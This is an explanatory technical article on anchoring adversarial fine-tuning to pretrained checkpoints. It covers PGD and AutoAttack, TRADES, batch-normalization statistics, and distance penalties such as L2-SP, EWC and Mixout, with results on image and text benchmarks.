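# Anchoring adversarial fine-tuning to pretrained weights and normalization statistics

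## What does adversarial fine-tuning change in a pretrained model?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples instead of ordinary inputs. Adversarial fine-tuning applies this defence to a pretrained network. A developer takes a pretrained checkpoint (the saved weights and statistics of a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet), replaces its last layer with one that fits the new classes, and continues training on adversarial examples made from images in the new task, known as the downstream task. Full fine-tuning can change almost every weight and statistic in the network.

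Adversarial fine-tuning makes a pretrained model more resistant to attacks but usually less accurate on ordinary images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, measured this drop in accuracy for two ordinary pretrained vision transformers on five image datasets. Training against changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the drop was at least 10%. They tested only image classifiers and left open whether language models behave the same way.

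An anchor is any method that ties the model to its pretrained checkpoint during adversarial fine-tuning, to try to keep some of the checkpoint's accuracy. Some anchors penalize or limit the distance between the current weights and the pretrained ones. Others keep separate or pretrained statistics in the normalization layers, alongside those computed from adversarial images.

### The objective and the attacks

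Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its label and L for the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel by more than the perturbation limit ε (commonly 4/255 or 8/255). The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case loss. Pretraining only sets the value of θ from which the minimization starts, and no term in the formula keeps θ near that value.

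No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then moves any pixel that has passed the limit ε back to it. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, so a pixel can reach its limit in four steps and has six more in which it can move in a different direction.

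Experiments by Mądry and colleagues give some reason to trust ten-step PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, though they allowed that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 benchmark of fine-tuning choices, reports that ten-step training takes about ten times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning. Both the benchmark and Ngnawé and colleagues use APGD, a variant that sets its own step size, so their robust accuracies are not strictly comparable with PGD-10 figures.

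A network can also look robust because PGD happens to fail on it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which guards against this by running four attacks with fixed settings and counting an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. Two of the four are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) was tested on Stanford Dogs, a set of images of 120 breeds. Its robust accuracy was 19.80% under PGD-10 but 12.30% under AutoAttack.

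The objective above trains on attacked images only. TRADES, the main alternative, keeps a term for the clean image and adds a second for consistency:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

In this formula, f(x) and f(x′) are the network's class probabilities for the clean and attacked images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how strongly the loss penalizes disagreement. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the original TRADES paper, derives this form by splitting the error under attack into the ordinary error on clean images and the error on images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

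Implementations differ in how they find the attacked input x′. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) takes gradient steps on the divergence, with the prediction on x′ as its first argument. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) attacks the ordinary classification loss instead, so that both training methods use the same perturbations.

The clean term in TRADES does not necessarily protect clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), Liu and colleagues got 87.06% clean accuracy from TRADES with β = 6 and 89.77% from plain adversarial training, though TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 50.31% to 48.46%. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, TRADES had lower accuracy on both measures. TRADES is also not an anchor, because both of its predictions come from the current network rather than the pretrained one.

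### What batch normalization stores

The weights are only part of what a checkpoint holds. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks also contain batch normalization (BN) layers, which rescale the signal in each channel before passing it on:

$$\mathrm{BN}(h)=a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are the normalization statistics, and the layer computes them from data. The scale a and shift b are learned parameters, which gradient descent adjusts like any other weight. (Practical versions add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

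During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch, so an image's output depends partly on the other images in the batch. The layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ, which it updates slightly with each batch and uses at test time. If every batch in adversarial fine-tuning consists of attacked images, the stored averages describe attacked images, but the layer also uses them to normalize clean test images.

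Suppose, for illustration, that a clean image produces an activation of 1.8 in some channel. With a pretrained mean of 0.5 and deviation of 1.0, the normalized value is (1.8 − 0.5)/1.0 = 1.30. If adversarial training has moved the mean to 0.8 and the deviation to 1.3, the same activation becomes (1.8 − 0.8)/1.3 = 0.77. The next layer receives a signal about 40% weaker, even though the image and the incoming weights are the same. A learned scale of 1.3 and shift of 0.3 would undo the difference exactly. Changing the statistics can therefore have the same effect as changing the scale and shift, so an experiment that changes both at once can't show which one mattered.

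BN has another property that complicates any talk of "distance" from a checkpoint. Multiply the weights feeding into the layer by a positive constant c, and the activation, the batch mean and the batch deviation all grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{ch-c\mu}{c\sigma}=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the example, doubling the weights turns 1.8 into 3.6 but does not change the normalized output. If the batch mean and deviation were 0.5 and 1.0, they become 1.0 and 2.0, so the result is still 1.30. Weights can therefore move far from their pretrained values without changing what the network computes, though a penalty on weight distance would still increase.

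This holds only while the statistics are computed from the batch. If they are frozen at 0.5 and 1.0, doubling the weights changes the output from 1.30 to 3.10.

The invariance affects the speed of training too. Liu and colleagues derive the relation

$$\|\nabla_w L\|=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_u L\|$$

where w is the weight vector feeding one channel and u is the vector of length one in the same direction. Halve the weights and the gradient doubles. Weight decay, the routine practice of shrinking weights towards zero, thus raises the effective learning rate as a side effect in a network with ordinary BN. Frozen statistics break this link.

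### Standard and robust starting points

The features an anchor preserves depend on how the checkpoint was pretrained. Standard pretraining uses only clean data, and the resulting network may rely on patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily alter. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls these "highly predictive, non-robust features" and hypothesizes that ordinary fine-tuning gains accuracy partly by learning more of them. Anchoring to a standard checkpoint preserves features that are useful on clean images, some of which may be fragile. Robust pretraining uses adversarial examples from the start, so anchoring to a robust checkpoint can also preserve some resistance to attack.

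Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, make the dependence precise for a network that computes features g(x) and then applies a linear layer with weights W to get class scores f(x). If the network assigns x to class y, no perturbation δ can change that answer as long as

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

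The left side is how far the attack shifts the features. The right side is the lead of the chosen class over its nearest rival, scaled by the weights. If the pretrained features shift easily, the linear layer needs a large lead to be safe. Meeting the condition guarantees that the network withstands the attack, but a network can also withstand it without meeting the condition. The condition also assumes that fine-tuning leaves the features fixed, which is the extreme case where the anchor is too strong to let them move.

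Even a robustly pretrained model may be much less robust on a developer's data than on its pretraining data. Nern and colleagues trained linear layers for CIFAR-10 on top of two robustly pretrained networks. An attack raised the loss by 0.74 when the pretraining data was CIFAR-100, which has similar small images, and by 4.14 when it was ImageNet. They suspect the larger increase is due to the large difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images.

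Theory for a much simpler model suggests that it helps to start from a robust pretrained model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies networks that learn a new task from clean examples in their input, without further training. Adversarial pretraining makes such a network robust on the new task but can reduce its clean accuracy. Standard pretraining does not make it robust, even with unlimited data.

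The most direct comparison for adversarially fine-tuned image classifiers comes from Liu and colleagues, whose TWINS method pairs frozen pretrained BN statistics with newly computed ones. Before testing TWINS, they ran plain adversarial fine-tuning on a ResNet-50 starting from random weights, a standard ImageNet checkpoint, and a robust checkpoint pretrained at 4/255. They used PGD-10 at 8/255 for both fine-tuning and testing. The CUB200 dataset covers 200 bird species.

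| Starting point | Accuracy | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Clean | 48.99 | 12.38 | 7.27 |
| Standard | Clean | 64.66 | 53.30 | 41.99 |
| Robust | Clean | 75.90 | 65.74 | 60.09 |
| Random | PGD-10 | 31.78 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Standard | PGD-10 | 39.86 | 19.68 | 13.32 |
| Robust | PGD-10 | 48.37 | 26.60 | 19.80 |

The random start did worst even though it had 120 epochs (passes through the training data) against 60 for the others. More surprisingly, the robust start improved clean accuracy more than accuracy under PGD-10 on all three datasets. On Stanford Dogs, it added 18 points of clean accuracy over the standard start but only 6.5 points under PGD-10. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Although Liu and colleagues reported the better of two runs for their baselines, the robust start's clean accuracy over three runs averaged 75.31%, 65.51% and 59.50% on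 the three datasets, with standard deviations of about half a point or less.

They concluded that robust pretraining is "indispensable" to downstream robustness. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this is too strong.

Ngnawé and colleagues studied why adversarial fine-tuning does so badly when it starts from standard pretrained weights. If the attack is at full strength from the first epoch, the network hardly learns the new task for a long time. In 50-epoch runs with an attack strength of 4/255, validation accuracy began to climb around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models and after epoch 30 on one of aircraft. Models with longer delays ended up performing worse. To address this, they train on clean images for 12 epochs, then increase the attack linearly until it reaches full strength at epoch 37.

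For a standard ResNet-50 at 8/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 53.59% to 67.56% on Caltech-256, from 30.89% to 59.49% on CUB200 and from 1.50% to 57.10% on the cars. Robust accuracy under ten-step APGD rose from 1.20% to 8.50% on the cars, barely changed on CUB200 (8.27% to 8.68%) and fell from 26.78% to 23.01% on Caltech-256. So a large part of the clean accuracy that standard checkpoints seemed to lack depended on when the attack began, but most of their robustness gap remained. The robust checkpoint also kept an advantage in clean accuracy. On the cars, a robust ResNet-50 reached 59.60% without the schedule and 76.80% with it.

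The other study, *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, covers 1,440 combinations of network, loss, dataset and fine-tuning method, all trained at 4/255. Robust checkpoints took the top three places after five epochs of full fine-tuning, and again when only the last layer was trainable. After 50 epochs, a convolutional network with standard pretraining ranked first, and the best robust checkpoint ranked ninth. That ranking pools results on clean images, several types of attack and everyday corruptions such as blur, so it does not measure robust accuracy alone. The top network had also been trained on ImageNet-22k, which is far larger than the ImageNet-1k used for every robust checkpoint in the study. Even so, the results suggest that robust pretraining is not indispensable and that it helps most when fine-tuning is short or restricted.

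Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tried to separate the robustness a model inherits from its checkpoint from the robustness it learns during fine-tuning, by running ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust checkpoint. For full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer on Caltech-256, they attributed 99% of the final robustness under PGD-10 to the adversarial fine-tuning. The checkpoint still mattered, since robust checkpoints beat standard ones in every setting they tried, including full fine-tuning. CLIP, which was trained on a much larger collection of images and captions, was no substitute. The comparison shows that ordinary fine-tuning wipes out inherited robustness when all the weights can change, but it does not measure how much survives adversarial fine-tuning, the quantity an anchor is supposed to increase.

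### Accuracy on which task?

Another reason to stay close to a checkpoint is to keep the abilities the model already had. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images paired with their captions, then tests it on classification datasets not used in the fine-tuning. The best version averages 55.84% accuracy on clean images and 38.39% under attack at 1/255. Forgetting would defeat the purpose of this model, which is to work on tasks it was not trained for.

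In downstream adversarial fine-tuning, by contrast, forgetting matters only if it lowers accuracy on the new task. A network fine-tuned to classify dog breeds has lost its old classification layer and won't be used to label ImageNet again. An anchor should therefore be judged by clean and robust accuracy on the downstream task, compared with fine-tuning without the anchor from the same checkpoint, on the same data and with the same attack. The checkpoint is the easiest of these to overlook. If the anchored model starts from a robust checkpoint and the unanchored one from a standard checkpoint, that difference alone could give the anchored model an 18-point lead on Stanford Dogs.

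## How does a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights work?

A distance penalty keeps the pretrained weights in the objective throughout adversarial fine-tuning, by adding a cost that grows as the network moves away from them:

$$\min_{\theta,v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,v,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

Here θ₀ denotes the weights of the checkpoint, θ their current values and v the weights of the new output layer. The last term squares the change in each weight, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by λ/2, so λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty excludes v because the new layer starts from random values rather than pretrained ones.

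Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, named this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". They studied ordinary fine-tuning and gave the new layer a separate penalty that pulls it towards zero. Language-model researchers usually call the method pretrained weight decay. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, used it on the language model BERT and put no penalty on the new layer.

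### The pull on each weight

The penalty does not involve the image x, so it has no effect on how PGD searches for a perturbation. It matters only when the weights update. If g is the gradient of the adversarial loss and η the learning rate, one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g-\eta\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)$$

With ordinary weight decay, the last term is ηλθ, which pulls every weight towards zero. If a weight has a pretrained value of 0.5, L2-SP does not pull on it at the start of fine-tuning, while weight decay already pulls it down with a force of 0.5λ. If training lowers the weight to 0.3, L2-SP pulls it back up, while weight decay pulls it further down. Weight decay can therefore move a network away from its checkpoint even when doing so does not reduce the loss on the new task.

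In ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet, Li and colleagues found that replacing weight decay with L2-SP raised accuracy on Stanford Dogs from 81.4% to 85.1%. When they put the original output layer back, accuracy on ImageNet, the network's original task, had fallen by 14.1 points with weight decay but by only 4.7 with L2-SP. The penalty added less than 1% to the computation in each training step. However, *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) found no noticeable improvement from pretrained weight decay on four language tasks.

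Some papers write the penalty without the square, as λ‖θ − θ₀‖. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, define it this way for their adversarial experiments. The gradient then becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2}$$

The gradient of the unsquared penalty always has length λ, however far the network has moved from the pretrained weights. The gradient of the squared penalty grows with distance, from 0.1λ at a distance of 0.1 to 10λ at a distance of 10. Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the formulas match. Dong and colleagues chose 0.01 for one dataset and 0.005 for another, and Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.10 with the squared form, but the same 0.01 can pull the weights back with very different strength under the two formulas.

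### A quadratic example

A single weight is enough to show where the penalty stops the network. Suppose the weight starts at w₀ and the adversarial loss around it is a parabola with its lowest point at w\*. The full objective is

$$J(w)=\frac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}(w-w_0)^2$$

where a is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from w\*. (It has nothing to do with the BN scale, for which the previous section used the same letter.) At the minimum, the derivative a(w − w\*) + λ(w − w₀) equals zero, which gives

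$$w-w_0=\frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,(w^*-w_0)$$

Under a penalty of strength λ, a weight with curvature a moves a/(a + λ) of the way from its pretrained value to the adversarial optimum. With λ = 1, a weight with curvature 4 moves 80% of the way, while one with curvature 0.1 moves about 9%.

| Penalty strength λ | Share travelled, curvature 4 | Share travelled, curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 50% |
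| 1 | 80% | 9% |
| 10 | 29% | 1% |

The penalty mostly holds back the weights that matter least to the adversarial loss. Suppose each of the two weights starts at a distance of 1 from the value that minimizes this loss. With λ = 1, their combined loss falls from 2.05 to about 0.12, achieving 94% of the possible improvement, but the squared distance from the checkpoint is about a third of what it would be without the penalty.

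Li and colleagues derive the same result for a whole network, where the curvatures belong to directions in weight space (the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives) instead of individual weights. Their appendix omits the factor of one half from the penalty, but the formula is correct only with it. Without it, the share would be a/(a + 2λ).

An unsquared penalty on each weight's distance can stop some weights from moving at all. With λ = 1 and a distance of 1 to travel, the weight with curvature 4 goes 75% of the way, but the weight with curvature 0.1 stays at its pretrained value, because the loss gradient there has size 0.1 and the penalty's gradient has a constant size of 1. Li and colleagues tested such a penalty under the name L1-SP and found that it performed rather poorly. Its gradient jumps at the pretrained value, where training starts, and stochastic gradient descent handles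 such jumps badly.

### What the example predicts for clean and robust accuracy

The penalty keeps the network near its checkpoint, but this does not necessarily keep it accurate on clean images from the new task. Suppose a weight starts at 0, the clean loss on the new task is lowest at 0.6, and the adversarial loss is lowest at 1 with curvature 4. Without a penalty, the weight ends at 1. With λ = 1 it ends at 0.8, and with λ = 4 it ends at 0.5, closer to the clean optimum. With λ = 12 it ends at 0.25, well below both optima. As λ grows, the clean loss first falls and then rises, while the adversarial loss rises throughout.

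The example therefore predicts that a moderate penalty gains some clean accuracy but loses some robust accuracy, and that a strong one lowers both. The tradeoff is best in directions where the clean loss is sensitive to a change in the weights and the adversarial loss is not, because there the penalty can prevent damage to clean accuracy with little loss of robust accuracy. Only experiments can show whether a real network has many such directions.

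If the clean optimum lies beyond the adversarial one, at 1.2 for example, any pull towards the checkpoint makes both losses worse. This is most likely when the new task differs a lot from the pretraining task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) gives some evidence from ordinary fine-tuning. It found that L2-SP beat weight decay on Caltech, whose everyday objects resemble those in ImageNet, but did worse on datasets chosen because they differ from ImageNet. For all the datasets except Caltech, most settings worked best with L2-SP on the lower layers and weight decay on the upper ones, which left the upper layers free to specialize.

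The prediction can also fail because the loss of a deep network is not a parabola. In adversarial training, the attack changes whenever the weights change, so the curvature changes too. If the loss is nearly flat during the long delay that Ngnawé and colleagues observed under full-strength attacks, even a weak penalty might keep the network stuck. The starting point also seems to matter, whereas a parabola has the same minimum wherever training starts. In earlier work that Li and colleagues discuss, a network trained from random weights with the L2-SP penalty did about as well as one trained from scratch, so the penalty seems to help only when training also starts from the pretrained weights.

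All of this concerns the loss on the training images. A penalty might also reduce overfitting and so improve both clean and robust accuracy on test images. The theory supporting this possibility comes mostly from work on hard limits on the distance from the pretrained weights.

### Hard limits and limits for each layer

A developer can forbid the network from going past a certain distance instead of charging it for every movement. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, do this with a projection after each gradient step. If the step produces weights Ŵ in some layer, they replace them with

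$$W=W_0+\frac{\hat W-W_0}{\max\big(1,\;\|\hat W-W_0\|/\gamma\big)}$$

where W₀ holds the layer's pretrained weights and γ is the largest distance allowed. If two weights have moved by 3 and 4, their distance from the checkpoint is 5. With γ = 2, the projection multiplies both changes by 0.4, to give 1.2 and 1.6, and the distance is now exactly 2. PGD uses the same kind of operation to keep a perturbation within ε, but here the projection limits the weights instead of the pixels. Inside the limit, nothing pulls the weights back.

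For linear models, penalties and limits are interchangeable, since each penalty strength λ corresponds to some limit γ. Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence doesn't hold for deep networks. In their measurements after training, many layers under a hard limit were at the boundary, but the penalty produced no similar pattern. They also questioned Euclidean distance, which adds up squared changes across a whole layer. Their alternative, the MARS norm, adds up the absolute changes in each row of the weight matrix (the weights that feed one output) and takes the largest total. A limit on this norm prevents any single output from changing a lot, even if the rest of the layer doesn't change.

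Researchers disagree about whether hard limits work better than penalties such as L2-SP. In ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-101, Gouk and colleagues got 60.16% accuracy on an aircraft dataset with L2-SP, 69.61% with a Euclidean limit and 72.04% with a MARS limit. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, got 74.09% with L2-SP and 74.90% with a Euclidean limit on the same kind of network and task. L2-SP did better on five of their seven datasets, though by as little as 0.04 points. Results for the same method differ more between the two papers than results for the two methods differ within Li and Zhang's, so the rest of the training procedure may matter more than the choice between a penalty and a limit.

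Li and Zhang also asked whether every layer should have the same limit. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on seven datasets and measured how far each layer moved relative to the size of its pretrained weights. The layers near the input moved little and those near the output moved much more. A single limit for all layers therefore restricted only the top ones. They proposed limits that grow with depth:

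$$\|W_i-W_{0,i}\|\le D\,\gamma^{\,i-1}$$

where i numbers the layers from the input, D is the limit for the first layer and γ is now a growth factor greater than 1. With D = 1 and γ = 2, the first four limits are 1, 2, 4 and 8. In practice, they set one limit for each of the four blocks of a ResNet.

This pattern may not suit adversarial fine-tuning, because it comes from networks trained on clean images. Gouk and colleagues suggest giving the early layers more freedom when the classes stay the same but the images look different, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify paintings. Attacked images also differ from the pretraining images in their pixels. If a network has to change its early layers to resist attacks, tight limits on those layers could reduce robust accuracy.

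### Weighting each weight by its importance

L2-SP charges the same price for moving any weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead charge more for moving the weights that mattered most to the old task. They compare their penalty to a set of springs with different stiffnesses and call the method elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

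$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\,|\,x,\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher information F_i is large when a small change to weight i greatly changes the probability that the network assigns to its answer. In the quadratic example, the weight now travels a fraction a/(a + λF_i) of the way to the adversarial optimum. With a = 4 and λ = 1, this is 98% for a weight with F_i = 0.1 and 10% for a weight with F_i = 36.

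The penalty comes from treating the old task as prior evidence that makes some settings of the weights more probable than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this distribution by a bell curve centred on θ₀. The larger a weight's F, the narrower the curve is for that weight. The curve's negative logarithm gives the quadratic penalty. To keep the calculation manageable, they use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one number for each weight. This ignores cases where two weights can change safely together but not separately. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) sets out the same diagonal approximation, so it remains in use.

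EWC needs data from the old task to estimate F, but perhaps not much. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough for its models on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues estimated F from the pretraining images and the network's own predicted probabilities, so they didn't need labels.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit classification tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. A penalty equally strong on every weight preserved accuracy on the old task but kept the network from learning the new one properly. With EWC, the network did well on both. However, their goal was to preserve accuracy on the old task, which matters little in downstream fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues added Fisher weights to L2-SP, accuracy on Stanford Dogs stayed at 85.1%, while the loss of accuracy on ImageNet shrank from 4.7 points to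 4.2. Fisher weights from a standard checkpoint measure how much each network weight matters for classifying clean ImageNet images, and different network weights may matter for telling dog breeds apart, with or without an attack.

### Mixout

Mixout keeps a network near its checkpoint without adding any term to the loss. At each training step, it picks weights at random with probability p and swaps them back to their pretrained values for that step. Lee and colleagues swap all the weights that leave a randomly chosen neuron, whereas Dong and colleagues describe a version that picks each weight separately. To keep the average value right, Mixout also exaggerates the weights that it does not swap:

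$$\tilde w=\begin{cases}w_0 & \text{with probability } p\\[4pt] w_0+\dfrac{w-w_0}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

If a weight has moved from its pretrained value of 0.5 to 0.7 and the swap probability p is 0.6, the network uses 0.5 in 60% of training steps and 0.5 + 0.2/0.4 = 1.0 in the other 40%. These average to 0.7, the current value, which the network uses at test time without swapping. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, works similarly but replaces weights with zero.

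Random swapping has the effect of a penalty because the noise grows with the distance from the checkpoint. A weight that has not moved is the same whether Mixout swaps it or not, while a weight that has moved far jumps between two very different values and raises the average loss. Lee and colleagues prove that this average loss is at least

$$L(w)+\frac{mp}{2(1-p)}\,\|w-w_0\|^2$$

where m measures how strongly the loss curves. Mixout thus behaves like a squared penalty of strength mp/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is roughly a single bowl with no flat directions. Deep networks don't have such a loss, so the result is a guide to how Mixout behaves and not a guarantee.

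Mixout differs from L2-SP in an important way that the quadratic example makes visible. If Mixout swaps each weight independently, the effective penalty on a weight with curvature a is ap/(1 − p). Putting this into the formula for the share travelled gives

$$\frac{a}{a+ap/(1-p)}=1-p$$

Under Mixout the curvature cancels, so with p = 0.6 the weights with curvature 4 and 0.1 both move 40% of the way. L2-SP allows the changes that reduce the adversarial loss most and blocks the rest, while Mixout shortens all of them by the same proportion. In this simple setting, Mixout would lose more robustness than L2-SP for the same total distance from the checkpoint.

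Lee and colleagues found that Mixout made ordinary fine-tuning of BERT more reliable on small datasets. On a test of grammatical judgement, one of 20 runs failed to beat chance with Mixout, compared with six of 20 with pretrained weight decay. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* later found Mixout's effect less consistent with a corrected version of the optimizer, which generally improved the results of the other methods too.

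### Why staying close might help on new images

One argument for limiting the distance from the pretrained weights is that it helps a network generalize, meaning do well on images outside its training set. A network whose weights can move anywhere can fit almost any set of labels, including accidental patterns in a small dataset. If the weights must stay near their pretrained values, the network can fit fewer sets of labels, so good accuracy on the training set is better evidence that it has learned patterns that also hold for new images.

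Gouk and colleagues turn this into a bound. Leaving out constants and a term that depends only on the size of the dataset and the desired confidence, they show that with high probability

$$\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\sum_j\frac{D_j}{B_j}\right)\prod_j 2B_j$$

Here m is the number of training images, D_j is the limit on how far layer j can move, and B_j is a limit on the size of its weights, both measured with the MARS norm. Halving every D_j halves the right side, and quadrupling m would do the same. Li and Zhang prove a different bound that also grows with the distances. In their experiments, tighter limits narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

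Both bounds apply to the loss on unperturbed images after ordinary fine-tuning, not to the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimizes. Even for ordinary training, Gouk and colleagues found their bounds too loose to guarantee anything useful about test accuracy.

There is still some reason to expect the penalty to help in adversarial fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues point out that overfitting is a dominant problem in adversarial training, so a method that reduces it could help more there than in ordinary fine-tuning. They also measured how far language models moved from the checkpoint during adversarial fine-tuning on film reviews. The distance kept growing throughout training and was larger when they put more weight on robustness. A penalty could therefore restrain a lot of movement, but the measurements do not show how much of that movement was harmful.

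### Equal distances can mean very different changes

Distance between weights is only a rough measure of how much a network's behaviour has changed. Batch normalization (BN) provides a clear example because it is scale invariant. Suppose two weights, 3 and 4, feed a channel before a BN layer that uses batch statistics. Doubling them to 6 and 8 moves them a distance of 5 without changing the layer's output. Changing them to −1 and 7 also moves them a distance of 5, but it turns the weight vector by 45 degrees, so the channel responds to a different pattern in the image. The L2-SP penalty is the same for both changes.

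This also complicates the comparison between L2-SP and weight decay. Weight decay raises the effective learning rate of the weights before a BN layer, while L2-SP holds those weights near their pretrained size. Replacing weight decay with L2-SP therefore changes both the effective learning rate and the point towards which the weights are pulled, so some of the gain that Li and colleagues measured on ResNets could come from the learning rate.

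The same problem occurs in networks without BN. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that many settings of the weights give a network the same performance, so they expect a good solution to the new task somewhere near the old weights. But it also means that a network can be far from its checkpoint and behave almost identically. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves the network's outputs the same.

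The effect of changing a weight also depends on the inputs. A weight that responds only to textures absent from the new dataset can change a lot without affecting accuracy there, but even a small change may matter a lot if every image activates the weight. For these reasons, Dong and colleagues argue that an anchor should compare what the pretrained and current networks compute. Their method, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), trains the current model so that its features for an attacked text help identify the pretrained model's features for the original text, among texts with the same label.

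Even so, a weight penalty can preserve much of what a network computes. Li and colleagues compared each unit's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, using R², which is 1 when the old activations predict the new ones exactly. With L2-SP, R² was close to 1 in the first layers and still around 0.6 in the deepest ones. With weight decay, the early layers had already changed noticeably, and R² was quite low in the deepest ones.

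That comparison used only clean images. In adversarial fine-tuning, batches of attacked images also shift the running statistics in the BN layers. No penalty on the weights can prevent this, even if λ were large enough to keep every pretrained weight fixed.

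## How much clean accuracy do distance penalties keep, and at what robust cost?

Penalties on weight distance have kept little or no extra clean accuracy in adversarial fine-tuning, and they have often lowered robust accuracy. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from Dong and colleagues, who compared plain adversarial fine-tuning of language models with three anchored versions: pretrained weight decay, Mixout and their own method, RIFT. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which have no batch normalization layers and so no stored batch statistics that can drift. The experiments therefore test the weight penalty on its own.

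### The tests on text

The models learned two tasks. On IMDB, they classified film reviews as positive or negative. On SNLI, they read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

An attacker can replace any word with one of similar meaning, though on SNLI only in the second sentence. That sentence allows about 6.5⁴ (roughly 1,800) combinations on average, while a film review allows about 6¹⁰⁸. That is too many to try, so Dong and colleagues used two search methods. The Genetic attack starts with 60 altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones over 40 rounds, using only substitutes that a language model rates as plausible in context. PWWS ranks words by how much they affect the prediction and replaces the important ones first. It doesn't check substitutes with a language model, which may be why it does more damage to every adversarially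 trained model in the study.

The attack used in training blends the vectors that represent a word and its substitutes instead of swapping one word for another. The training loss has the same form as TRADES, with β = 10 on IMDB and β = 5 on SNLI, so even the model trained without an anchor has a loss term for clean text.

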